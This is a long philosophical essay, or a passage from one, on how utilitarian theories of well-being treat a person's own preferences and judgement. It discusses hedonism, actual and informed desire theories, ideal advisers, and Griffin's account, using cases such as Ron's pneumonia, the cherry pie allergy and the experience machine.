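# Preference, Autonomy and Self-Assessment in Utilitarian Accounts of Well-Being, and Whose Judgement of a Person's Interests to Trust

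## What is in dispute when utilitarians ask whose judgement of well-being counts?

Utilitarianism is the moral view that well-being is what ultimately matters, and that people ought to bring about as much of it as they can, counting everyone's equally. Jeremy Bentham gave the view its classical form in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth. To follow it, people need to know what well-being is, and utilitarians have never agreed on that. Much of their disagreement is about whether a person's choices, wants and opinion of her own life help to make that life go well or are only evidence of how well it is going, and about what other people may do when she seems to be wrong about her own well-being.

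The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good because of what it leads to. Philosophers also call this prudential value, to distinguish it from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity, for example, may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker also calls well-being "welfare" and "individual utility", and distinguishes its constituents, which improve a life in themselves, from mere means to it, such as money, medicine and sleep.

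Hooker also has a test for telling the two apart. We imagine two possible lives for one person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of some candidate good, such as friendship, and ask which is better for the person living it. If we judge the life with more friendship better, extra enjoyment from the friendship may explain the whole difference. Friendship therefore passes only if it still makes a difference once we set aside enjoyment and anything else that came with it. The test relies on intuition, which is a weakness, but every rival theory of well-being also relies on reflective judgement at some point.

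Theories of well-being fall into four main families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure minus pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one ever finds out. Objective-list theorists hold that several things improve a life, and that at least some of them do so whether or not the person wants them. Hooker's list has pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Life-satisfaction theorists, such as L. W. Sumner, explain well-being through a person's satisfaction with her own life.

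Hooker gives a case on which theories of well-being differ. An amateur sleuth spends her last five years trying to find out what happened to a missing child, and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case. For a hedonist, the failure in itself did not make her life worse, because her life felt exactly as it would have if she had succeeded. A desire theorist thinks it made her life much worse, because she did not get what she most wanted. An objective-list theorist will add that she lacked an achievement she thought she had. A life-satisfaction theorist who asked only whether she was satisfied would have to agree with the hedonist.

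### From pleasure to preference

Bentham was a straightforward hedonist. He opened his main work on morals by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and he valued an experience chiefly by how long it lasted and how intense it was. On this view, a person's well-being depends on what they feel, and their opinion about those feelings is only evidence, which can be mistaken. As Hooker puts it, pleasures are open to introspection, but this does not guarantee that anyone introspects them correctly. People can also misremember how much they enjoyed a holiday or wrongly predict how much they will enjoy a job.

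Mill gave judgement a larger role. Critics such as Thomas Carlyle had complained that Bentham's scheme put the pleasures of animals on a level with those of art, and Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity. He proposed that the higher of two pleasures is the one chosen by "competent judges", people who have experienced both. Someone who knows only one of the two is not consulted, even about his own life, so the test differs from the view that each person knows best what is good for him.

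The test can also be read in two ways. The judges' choice may show that a pleasure was already superior, or it may be what makes the pleasure superior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the test in the first way, as a means of seeing which pleasures are more valuable. The second reading is close to one in *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism*, which describes Mill as arguably an early holder of the view that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. Sidgwick later formulated an account of that general kind, based on what a person would desire with perfect foresight, but did not ultimately accept it.

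The move from pleasure to preference came mostly through economics, and the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou was in the middle of it. Like Bentham, he thought of welfare as something in the mind, but he wanted to measure it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) defined economic welfare as, roughly, the part of welfare that can be related to "the measuring rod of money". He saw that money measures satisfaction only indirectly, because what people will pay for a thing shows how much they desire it, and the strength of a desire need not match the satisfaction from fulfilling it. He thought this mismatch mostly unimportant, except in choices between using resources now and saving them for the distant future, where he thought it serious enough to favour state action to conserve exhaustible resources. That argument works only if people's desires can be poor measures of their good, so Pigou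 cannot have thought that desire fulfilment and welfare were the same thing.

Pigou was more explicit thirty years later, when he wrote in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that a man's welfare "consists in his satisfactions". He complained that some economists had used the word "utility" interchangeably for satisfaction and for "desiredness". He took someone's choice of A over B to indicate that A is the greater satisfaction, or strictly that the person expects it to be.

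By then much of the economics profession had stopped caring about the difference. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, describes a change from "happiness theory" to "preference theory", which he dates from Vilfredo Pareto and especially John Hicks's work of 1939. He gives two reasons for it. Economists could drop an outdated psychology on which people pursue only pleasure, and they could work from choices, which anyone can observe, whereas assessing happiness depends on introspection.

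These are good reasons for an economist who wants to explain what people buy, but they don't obviously show that people are better off when they get what they prefer. One concerns motivation and the other measurement, while a utilitarian needs a claim about value. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, later welfare economists made such a claim by treating preference satisfaction as well-being itself, whereas Pigou had treated desire as a way to measure it. Decision theory contributed to this change, because Frank Ramsey had stipulated in 1926 that he would call whatever a person ultimately desires "goods", and it is easy to mistake that definition for a discovery about what is good for people.

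Harsanyi at least argued for the step openly. His principle of "preference autonomy", published in 1977, holds that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He applies the principle less strictly than this wording suggests, since he discounts preferences that rest on factual mistakes.

### The experience machine

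Philosophers had a different argument against equating well-being with pleasure. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you whatever experiences you thought most valuable or enjoyable. It might seem to you that you were writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You would not know that you were on the machine, and it would never break down. If well-being were only a matter of how life feels from the inside, it would be hard to see what could be wrong with plugging in for life. Nozick thought it would be a serious mistake, because we want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and on the machine we would only seem to.

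A desire theorist can explain what life in the experience machine lacks. Someone who longs to write a great novel wants to actually write one, not just to have it seem to her that she has, so the machine leaves her desire unfulfilled however convincing the illusion. Harsanyi argues similarly that nobody wants to live in a "fool's paradise", because people want actual love and respect, and an illusion of being loved does not give them that even if they could never tell the difference.

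The experience machine establishes less than its reputation suggests, particularly in support of desire theories. G. H. von Wright, Brian Barry and Richard Brandt had all defended preference-based accounts in the 1960s, and economists had moved earlier still, so the machine supported a shift already under way. More importantly, it counts against every theory on which only experiences matter, but it does not settle which alternative is right. An objective-list theorist can say that the person on the machine lacks real achievement and knowledge, and that these are good for her whether she wants them or not. The machine counts as strongly against a simple life-satisfaction theory as against hedonism, because the person on it may be perfectly satisfied.

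Desire theorists need another argument against objective list theories, and they usually offer Peter Railton's 1986 claim that what is good for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of the facts. It does seem odd to claim to have benefited someone by giving her something that does not appeal to her and never will.

Hedonists also have a reply to the machine. People get more pleasure from novels and friendships when they care about them for their own sake than when they chase pleasure directly. A hedonist should therefore expect people to recoil from the machine, and can treat that reaction as a useful habit of mind but no guide to what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticizes writers who dismiss hedonism after only briefly considering the thought experiment, which seems fair. Still, the hedonist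 is asking people to distrust a very firm conviction about their own good, which is awkward for anyone who also wants to say that people know best.

### What "people know best" can mean

The saying conflates three claims. It may mean that a person's choice, preference or verdict is part of what is good for her, so that her life goes better partly because she picked, wanted or approves of it. It may mean that her choice or verdict is good evidence of what is good for her. Or it may mean that she has a right to decide, even when she decides badly.

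The difference between desire as a constituent of well-being and desire as evidence of it is easy to miss, because the things we want are usually also good. It is clearer in an old dispute about which comes first. Aristotle held that desire follows opinion, so we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do. Spinoza held that we deem a thing good because we desire it. On Aristotle's view, a desire is something like a judgement and so can be false, whereas on Spinoza's there is no prior goodness for it to be false about.

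An example from Harsanyi, with some details changed, illustrates all three claims. Ron has pneumonia, and drug A is the best treatment. He is convinced that drug B is better, but B is useless against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi uses the case to argue that what is good for Ron depends on what he would prefer if he knew the medical facts, but this doesn't settle what the doctor may do.

One can believe that Ron is wrong to choose B, and that nothing about B is good for him, and still believe that the decision is his. His choice is bad evidence of his good, because it rests on a false belief. But even if the choosing also adds nothing to his life, as a strict hedonist would say, it does not follow that a doctor who has explained everything and failed to persuade him may give him A by force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person can consistently combine a highly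 élitist theory of welfare with a strict ban on paternalism, and on some interpretations Mill came close to doing so.

In a variant of the case, both drugs will cure Ron, but A causes nausea and B keeps him awake at night. He has taken each before, and he asks for B. A hedonist doctor should give his request a lot of weight, because no one else knows how the two drugs felt to him, but only as evidence of which would cause him less discomfort. If a blood test predicted his discomfort better than he could, the doctor would have reason to go by the test. On the hedonist's assumptions, nothing is lost by replacing Ron's choice with a better indicator, and nothing so far gives him a right to insist on his choice.

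The constituent claim is that running one's own life is among the things that make it go well. If that is true, then even in the first version of the case, in which B does not work, there is something good for Ron in having his own decision carried out. This does not make his decision a better guide to pneumonia, nor does it automatically give him a right to decide. A utilitarian who values self-direction will weigh it against everything else, and the harm of untreated pneumonia may well outweigh it. If it does, the doctor who overrules Ron destroys something of value but is justified in doing so. A right to decide would constrain the doctor even when the weighing favoured overruling Ron.

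Different versions of the constituent claim also need separate treatment. Suppose Ron prefers drug B, but his doctor prescribes A and a pharmacist gives him B by mistake. His preference is fulfilled, though not through any decision of his. Someone who thinks fulfilled desires are what make a life go well should count this in his favour, but someone who prizes autonomy should not. If Ron later looks back and is pleased with his care, he is making a judgement that he could have reached after getting either drug.

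Many bad arguments about well-being confuse the three claims. Evidence that people often choose badly counts against the evidence claim, but not against the idea that choosing is valuable in itself. It weakens the case for a right to decide only if that case depends on people being good judges. Some defences of the right do depend on that, at least partly, including Mill's appeal to each adult as the best judge of his own interests. Utilitarians are especially vulnerable to this objection because they have to defend any right by its effects on well-being. Conversely, the claim that nobody may overrule Ron does not by itself give a reason to think that B is good for him.

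### Preference and goodness in symbols

To state the difference between the constituent and evidence claims exactly, let v(x) be how good outcome x is for a person, and u(x) how strongly she prefers it. An outcome here includes everything that follows from a choice, such as side effects. This matters in Ron's case because he sensibly prefers getting well to staying ill and is mistaken only about which drug leads to which outcome.

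On the simplest desire theory the two functions are one:

v(x) = u(x), for every outcome x.

The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit of fulfilling it. A person can still choose the wrong means, as Ron does, but cannot prefer x to y when both outcomes are fully described and y would be better for them.

On an evidential view, u(x) being greater than u(y) is only a reason to expect v(x) to be greater than v(y), and the strength of that reason depends on the person and the subject. Pigou held a view of this kind, with satisfaction in the place of v, and he saw two ways for u to be a poor guide. People may be mistaken about how much satisfaction a thing will bring. They may also judge this correctly but desire the thing out of proportion to the pleasure they expect, an observation he took from Sidgwick. Pigou compared two undergraduates of identical temperament making the same tour of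 the Continent, one poor and staying in youth hostels, the other rich and staying in luxury hotels, each used to his circumstances. He saw no reason to suppose that the rich one has the better time, and he thought this compatible with a man's preferring, at any given moment, to have more rather than less. In this example u is higher for luxury, but v may be much the same.

Pigou denied that satisfactions can be measured as lengths are. In his view, we can say that one satisfaction is greater than another, and in principle that one gap between satisfactions is wider than another, but never that one satisfaction is twice as great as another. He argued that choice reveals even less, since nobody ever gets to choose between the amount by which A exceeds B and the amount by which C exceeds D. Plain choices between goods therefore show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength.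 Decision theorists estimate strength from choices among gambles, taking the risk a person will run for something as a sign of how much it matters to her. This helps with u, but the original question remains of whether the resulting figures also measure v.

People who care about one another pose a harder problem for the identity. Suppose a daughter's operation goes well and raises her well-being by 10 units. Her mother wanted it to go well with a strength of 6, but gets no happier as a result. Adding up their preferences gives 16, but only the daughter is better off, by 10. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, bases its argument on this kind of multiple counting. It concludes that Harsanyi's own reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, followed through, lead on to happiness. A desire theorist can answer by counting only a person's desires about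 her own life, but then u and v are no longer the same function, and someone has to say which desires are about one's own life. Harsanyi had used parents' sacrifices as evidence against happiness theory, because parents plainly want more than their own happiness. But they also want more than their own good, which is a problem for his position too.

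## Should actual or informed preferences count?

People sometimes want things that will harm them, and this is the usual objection to the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood gives the example of a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he eats the pie, he gets what he wants but is much worse off.

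A desire theorist can easily deal with Ron's pneumonia, though it looks like the same problem. Ron wants drug B only because he thinks it will cure him, and most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood illustrates this restriction with a skier who hopes for snow in the mountains only because of a trip she has planned, which she then has to cancel. When the snow comes, it does her no good. But the restriction doesn't help with the man who wants the pie, because he wants it for its own sake.

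A theorist could try to avoid this difficulty by counting only preferences among complete outcomes, which is what x stood for in the equation v(x) = u(x). The man surely prefers an evening without pie to an evening of pie followed by a severe reaction. But people rarely want complete outcomes. They want a slice of pie, or a job, or to marry a particular person. The theorist would therefore mostly be counting what people would prefer if someone described every outcome to them in full, which is already a step away from what they actually want.

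Ignorance can lead people to want things that would be bad for them, and can keep them from wanting things that would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Another person has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Most preference theorists have responded to such cases by asking what people would want if they knew more.

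### From a perfect forecast to true preferences

Sidgwick gave an early formulation of the idea when he considered the view that a person's good is what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The intellectual part covers the allergy. The emotional part matters more for the marriage, since the woman could know every fact about her sweetheart's habits and still not grasp what twenty years with him would feel like. John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and what carrying out the plan would be like.

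Richard Brandt turned the idea into a test for the desires a person already has. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. In a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind at the right moments and sees which desires remain. Suppose a man works all hours because a poor childhood left him with a dread of running out of money, though he has plenty. His desire for still more money is rational if it would survive his dwelling on the facts of his finances in this way, and irrational otherwise.

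Brandt deliberately designed the procedure so that nobody tells the man that money is unimportant, because he was trying to define what is good for people without presupposing it. As a result, the test cannot guarantee sensible results. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He may know everything about grass and about his alternatives, and still want to count it. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect full information to remove such desires are unconsciously assuming that it removes desires for things not worth having. Making that assumption would mean giving up the desire theory, because the assumption requires some things to be worth having whether or not anyone wants them.

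Harsanyi gave his version in the same 1977 essay as his principle of preference autonomy. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Ron's manifest preference is for drug B, but his true preference is for drug A. Harsanyi added the condition about state of mind to Sidgwick's account, and it lets him discount what people want in a rage or a panic even when they have their facts right.

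Harsanyi also left antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, out of the utilitarian sum. He thought that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require anyone to help him hurt another. This reason excludes a sadist's preferences even if he is well informed. It concerns what morality should count, and leaves open whether a malicious person is better off when he gets his way. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that he is. On Heathwood's view, a terrorist who hates children and succeeds in making them suffer is doing well, and that is part of what outrages us. If Heathwood is right, Harsanyi's sum sometimes omits real well-being, which is awkward for a theory that judges outcomes by how much well-being they contain.

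### Caviar and the ideal adviser

All these accounts assume that what a better-informed version of a person would want is good for the person as she is. James Griffin, whose own standard for an "informed" desire requires more than information, gave a counterexample in *Well-Being* (1986). He would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but his palate is untrained, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him unless it was part of some sensible training of his tastes.

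The problem is that the informed Griffin differs from the actual one in more than his beliefs. In learning what is good about caviar, he also acquired the palate that makes it worth eating, and the actual Griffin has neither the knowledge nor the palate. The pie case doesn't show this difference, because learning about the allergy changes only the man's beliefs. With acquired tastes, and probably with many of the larger goods in life, a person cannot learn what the thing is like without becoming able to get more out of it.

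Peter Railton's account, also from 1986, changes the question put to the informed self. Call the actual person A and her fully informed version A+. The two views are then:

- Informed preference: x is good for A if A+ wants x for A+.
- Ideal adviser: x is good for A if A+ wants x for A.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie is far from home, miserable and craving a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whatever he might want to drink himself. Asking what the informed self would want for the actual self also deals with the caviar example, because the informed Griffin may love caviar and still want his actual self to have something else for dinner. Similarly, A+, the fully informed version of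 A, doesn't need a guidebook because she already knows everything in it, but she may well want A to have one.

This works only if A+ cares about A in the right way, and nothing in the description of her ensures that she does, since a person can know everything and still be unkind, even to herself. As Heathwood points out, A+ might find A's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wish her ill. She might think that if she ever became so uncultivated again, someone should shoot her or give her the caviar anyway.

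One could stipulate that the adviser is kind. Richard Arneson described one whose only aim is to advance the well-being of the person she advises, and Heathwood objects that such an account seems viciously circular. It explains what is good for the person by what the adviser wants for them, and explains what the adviser wants for them by what is good for them. Such an adviser might be an excellent source of evidence about well-being, as a good doctor is about health, but her advice could not be what makes anything good for the person.

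A defender can try to ensure that A+ cares about A, without mentioning well-being, by supposing that A+ knows she is about to turn back into A and will have to live with whatever she recommends. This gives her a personal stake in the advice, which deals with indifference but not with contempt. People do say that they would rather be dead than live in some diminished condition, even when they are talking about their own future. Yet someone who ends up in that condition may find that she very much wants to go on living.

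### Could anyone know enough to advise?

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel raised another objection to full-information theories. Sobel later explained that they could not see how anyone could perfectly forecast all the options that might be part of a person's life. In his example, an adviser compares all the first kisses a person might have had. She has to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone, but after the first one she can no longer find out.

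Whole lives raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a woman could become a nun or a war reporter. What convent life would be like for her depends partly on her never having seen a war. If A+ learns about the two lives by living them one after the other, the second will not be as it would have been for A. The convent may seem peaceful to someone who has just come back from the front, and stifling to someone who goes there straight from school. A+ might therefore prefer the convent if she tried reporting first, and reporting if she tried the convent first, and we have no more reason to trust the preference she forms in one order than in the other.

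Perhaps A+ could forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. Each life would then be as it would have been for A, but whoever compares them would still have one temperament and one set of concerns. Rosati's objection applies to this comparison. What a person notices and appreciates depends on her character, which would develop differently in the convent and at the front. The judge who remembers both has to assess a faith she may no longer share, or an appetite for danger that now repels her. There may be no standpoint from which she can fully appreciate both lives, and if there is one, it isn't clear that the person who occupies it is still a version of A.

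Velleman's objection applies to small choices too. Any set of facts can be presented in more than one way, and people react differently to each. A patient deciding on an operation might read a page of survival figures or watch a film of the surgery. Both can be accurate, yet she might want the operation after one and refuse it after the other. Requiring her to take in the facts vividly doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one vivid way to present them.

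These objections are much more serious for some choices than for others. The man with the pie needs only one fact, and it would put him off in almost any form. Not everyone who appeals to informed desires requires omniscience, either. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only completely accurate powers of imagination. A theorist could also accept that for lives as different as the nun's and the reporter's, there is sometimes no fact about which is better for her. That seems acceptable in an account of one person's choices, but it is a bigger problem for utilitarians, who have to compare people's lives and add up the results. Sobel still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available, though he grants that his 2009 article does not answer all the serious criticisms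 of them.

### Why should a desire theorist idealize at all?

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch argued that the theory would face a problem even if the adviser were possible and always gave the right answer. He was criticising subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she has a favourable attitude towards them. As Sobel recounts it, Enoch compared improving someone's desires to putting a new battery in a watch. A new battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it could not be wrong, even with a flat battery. Likewise, if a person's wanting something makes it good for her, there seems to be nothing for better-informed desires to get right. Improving her desires makes sense if they are evidence of a good that is already there, but then they do not make anything good.

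An idealizer may answer that informed desires fit our judgements about particular cases better. Enoch replied that one could construct any number of theories to fit those judgements, and that a repair made only for that reason is ad hoc. Lewis had pointed out that when people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, much as the theory recommends. Enoch thought they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about what is good. He conceded that his argument does not damage theorists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel observes, subjectivists, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, have typically offered their accounts as revisions of this kind.

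Sobel's own reply is that information puts a person in touch with facts of a different kind, about what the options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers vary the order of the flavours, have her cleanse her palate between them and make sure the toothpaste has worn off. They don't need to know which flavour will win or suppose that there is one she ought to like. The test is better than a spoonful straight after brushing her teeth because it lets her react to the ice cream itself. Sobel argues that, similarly, a desire based on a false picture of its object is not really for that object. The woman wants to marry the man she imagines, and someone who takes her desires seriously should care about what they are really for.

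Sobel also doubts that idealizers have been rigging their theories to get the answers they wanted. Full information would be a poor way to do that, since nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want.

Sobel's argument is convincing, but it justifies less idealization than many theories require. It supports Sidgwick's forecast. It does not obviously support Harsanyi's requirement of a calm state of mind, and it does not support his exclusion of malice, because an angry or malicious person may picture what he wants with complete accuracy.

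The argument does not fit the cherry pie case very well. The man may know exactly how the pie tastes but not what will happen to him an hour later. Sobel could say that the man's real option is to eat the pie with an allergy to cherries, so that the reaction is part of what the option is like. But if everything that follows from getting a thing counts as part of it, a desire for pie becomes a preference about the whole of one's future. It is more natural to say that the man really does want the pie and also wants not to be ill.

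### Staying with actual desires

The defence of actual desires begins with that description. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defended the simple theory against what he saw as a consensus for informed desires. Heathwood (2005) gives a detailed version of the defence, which depends on distinguishing two ways something can be bad for a person. It is bad in itself if a life containing it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad all things considered if she would lead a worse life with it than without it. A visit to the dentist may be bad in the first way but not in the second. Heathwood claims that eating the pie is bad only in the second way.

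In his theory, each fulfilled desire adds its strength to the person's well-being, and each frustrated desire subtracts its strength. The man's desires might look like this, with invented figures.

| What he wants | Strength | If he eats the pie | If he leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat the pie | 8 | +8 | −8 |
| Not to feel sick | 10 | −10 | +10 |
| To sleep through the night | 5 | −5 | +5 |
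| To go hiking in the morning | 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | | −13 | +13 |

Eating the pie leaves him 26 units worse off, and every desire in the table is one he actually has or will have. If we count only up to the last mouthful, before he feels anything, he has +8 instead of −8. That also seems right, because if he were going to die painlessly at that moment anyway, he would be better off having eaten the pie.

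One advantage of this reply is that it does not require guessing how information would change the man's desires. Informed-desire theorists usually assume that he would stop wanting the pie if he knew about the allergy, but he might not, since many people crave food that they know will make them ill.

Heathwood handles the unhappy marriage by counting a thing as good for a person only if she still wants it while she has it. Sidgwick had complained that the objects of our strongest desires often turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", which disappoint us once we have them. On Heathwood's theory these add nothing to well-being, because the desire has gone by the time the person gets them. Eden Lin, who argued in 2019 that subjectivists need not idealize, judges what is good for a person in each possible life by the attitudes she has in that life. This also explains the pineapple case, since the man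 likes pineapple in the life in which he tries it, and Lin does not need to appeal to what an ideal adviser would want for him.

The reply often covers people who never regret a mistake, because it compares whole lives, whether or not anyone regrets them. Imagine a woman who becomes an accountant because a careers test wrongly told her that she had no gift for music. She likes her work and never learns of the error. If her satisfactions minus her frustrations come to 500 over her life, and would have come to 600 had she become a violinist, the mistake left her 100 worse off. An actual-desire theory therefore allows that onlookers who can foresee what someone will want may be better placed than she is to judge what is good for her.

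But suppose the violinist's life, full of thwarted ambition, would have come to only 450, and that she would nevertheless have preferred it if she had fully understood both lives. On an informed-preference theory the careers test harmed her, while on Heathwood's it benefited her, and there are no further frustrated desires to count that would make the two theories agree. Heathwood accepts this kind of result in a milder case. Someone buys a gadget after a late-night infomercial, can afford it and stays pleased with it, and Heathwood says, "anti-paternalistically", that the purchase was good for him. That is easy to accept about a gadget but harder to accept about a career, and harder still about someone who has learned to want little because little was on offer.

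Adding up desires has worse consequences in other cases. Derek Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain. She will wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, and she will always have one ready. If the desire has a strength of 5, it adds 1,825 units a year, while a standing wish not to be an addict, with a strength of 2 a day, takes away only 730, so she should apparently accept. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, objects more generally that felt intensity is a bad measure of importance. A diner may desire the waiter's return with the ketchup more intensely than she desires any of her long-term goals. The pie table has the same weakness, because a craving of 30 would have made eating the pie the better choice. Heathwood can reply that he also counts how long a desire and its fulfilment last together, so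 the desire for ketchup counts for almost nothing, but this doesn't help with Parfit's case, where the desire is fulfilled every morning for life.

Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's whole life or large parts of it, and few people would prefer the addict's life. But a preference between whole lives counts for little if the person has no idea what those lives would be like, so this suggestion also depends on informed preferences and raises the same doubts about whether anyone could be informed enough.

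*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) instead counts only desires in which the thing genuinely appeals to the person. The addict is disposed to seek the drug, but it doesn't attract her. Heathwood applies the same idea to a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes. At every moment he does what he most wants, which is not to smoke, yet the month is bad for him. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, the effort would have brought him nothing. Idealizing his desires would help here, since a smoker who knew he had a month to live might not have wanted to quit. Heathwood rejects that solution because he thinks the problems of idealized theories make them untenable.

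Heathwood's restriction does not alter actual desires, but it still selects among them, and Enoch had said that similar restrictions need a rationale just as much as idealization does. Heathwood has the beginnings of a rationale, because people find it hard to believe that something could be good for a person if it never attracts her at all, and that thought is a large part of what makes desire theories plausible. He is not committed to the simple theory in his 2005 paper, where he says it is probably false for a different reason. The theory implies that a stranger's recovery makes your life go better if you are still hoping for it when it happens, even if you never hear of it.

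### What idealization costs

The man with the allergy would thank anyone who told him about the cherries, and the information would not set him at odds with himself. Sobel makes the same point about travellers who ask the locals where to eat. It would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her. If she would like butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, that is a fact about her, and the ice cream suits her even though she does not want it yet.

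In these examples the informed person differs from the actual person only by an added fact or taste. The more the person is idealized, the weaker the resemblance becomes. Raibley reports the objection that someone's idealized counterpart might be too different from her for its preferences to be a reliable guide to her good. He connects this with Rosati's requirement that a thing can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Preference theorists had used much the same idea, taken from Railton, against objective lists. But an adviser who has lived a thousand lives may recommend something the actual person doesn't care about, and preference theorists then have to defend what they objected to in objective lists.

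Rosati proposed a compromise in 1996. Roughly, the preferences that count are those a person would have under conditions that she accepts, when sober and aware, as giving those preferences authority. Ron might accept correction by the medical facts but see no reason to be bound by what he would want after ten years of study. This keeps the authority with the actual person, but it also lets her block correction. Someone who distrusts doctors on principle may not accept even the medical facts as a reason to revise what she wants, which makes it hard to explain what is wrong with her choosing a useless drug. Sobel resists the proposal, though he thinks it better than deferring to every actual desire.

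Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy made a person's own wants the final test of what is good for her. The more a theorist has to change her before she wants the right things, the weaker the sense in which those wants are her own. An objective-list theorist tells a recluse that friendship is good for him whatever he wants. An idealizer tells him that he would want friends if he were better informed, less fearful and used to company. The idealizer's claim is still about the recluse's preferences, and it would be false if no amount of experience would make him want friends. But both theorists tell the recluse that his present view of his own good is wrong, and the idealizer adds only that he would agree if he were changed in these ways.

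## What did Griffin think well-being is?

James Griffin, an American philosopher who spent his career at Oxford, used the caviar example against simple informed-preference theories because he thought that information alone was not enough to make a desire count. In *Well-Being* (1986), he asked how best to understand well-being, whether anyone can measure it, and where it fits in moral and political thought. His answer to the first question was, roughly, that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, provided that she wants it with a proper appreciation of what it is. According to Anthony Skelton's 2011 encyclopedia entry, *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )*, he offered this as an alternative to both hedonism and the objective list. However, the things he expected people to want under that condition look very like an objective list.

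Griffin argued for much of this account again in *Against the Taste Model* (1991), also published in Spanish as *Contra el modelo del gusto*, and returned to it in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Happiness* (1998). By then his account had become close to a plain list of the goods that make up well-being.

### Why neither feelings nor actual wants will do

A hedonist has to find something that all good experiences share. Finishing a marathon, reading to a child and following a difficult proof don't feel alike. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin denies that any single tone of feeling is common to everything that makes a life go well. He draws on Sidgwick to suggest that we might instead explain well-being by the fulfilment of desires. A hedonist may reply that these experiences have enjoyment in common.

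Griffin's other objection, in Skelton's summary, is that a bitter truth sometimes makes a life better than a comfortable delusion would. This objection does not depend on who is right in the dispute above. An old mathematician's best-known proof might contain a fatal error that his friends have noticed and he has not. He would certainly feel better if they kept quiet, but he might well want to know, and on Griffin's view knowing could be better for him even if it made his last years sadder.

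Sidgwick thought that nothing improves a person's life unless it enters their consciousness. Griffin calls this the experience requirement. His own account does without it, because he holds that a desire is fulfilled when its object comes about, whether or not the person finds out. A reputation among people one will never meet can therefore count as a good, but the account could also count far too much. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin gives the example of wanting our successors in the twenty-fifth century to flourish. Any moderately decent person would want that, but their flourishing will not improve her life. Griffin therefore counted only desires that "enter our lives", a condition that the economist Robert Sugden found imprecise in a Times Higher Education review of a volume of essays on Griffin.

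Griffin rejects actual desires for the familiar reason that people can get what they want and end up no better off, or worse. He suggests that economists keep using them because they suit theories that predict behaviour, and because satisfying them leaves the consumer sovereign and so avoids any suspicion of paternalism. Neither reason bears on what makes a life go well, and he thinks the second confuses respect for people's autonomy with concern for their quality of life. Ron's pneumonia illustrated the same confusion between a right to decide and good evidence of one's interests, and Griffin sees it in the working assumptions of economics.

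### What more a desire needs than facts and logic

Brandt called a desire rational if it survives criticism by facts and logic. Griffin tests this with a man who always wants to be the centre of attention. The man doesn't deny that this offends people and causes quarrels, and he has spent fifteen years in psychoanalysis contemplating these facts. He makes no mistake in logic, and he still craves attention. The craving is rational by Brandt's test, so satisfying it should be good for him. Griffin finds this hard to believe, though he grants that attention may spare the man some frustration.

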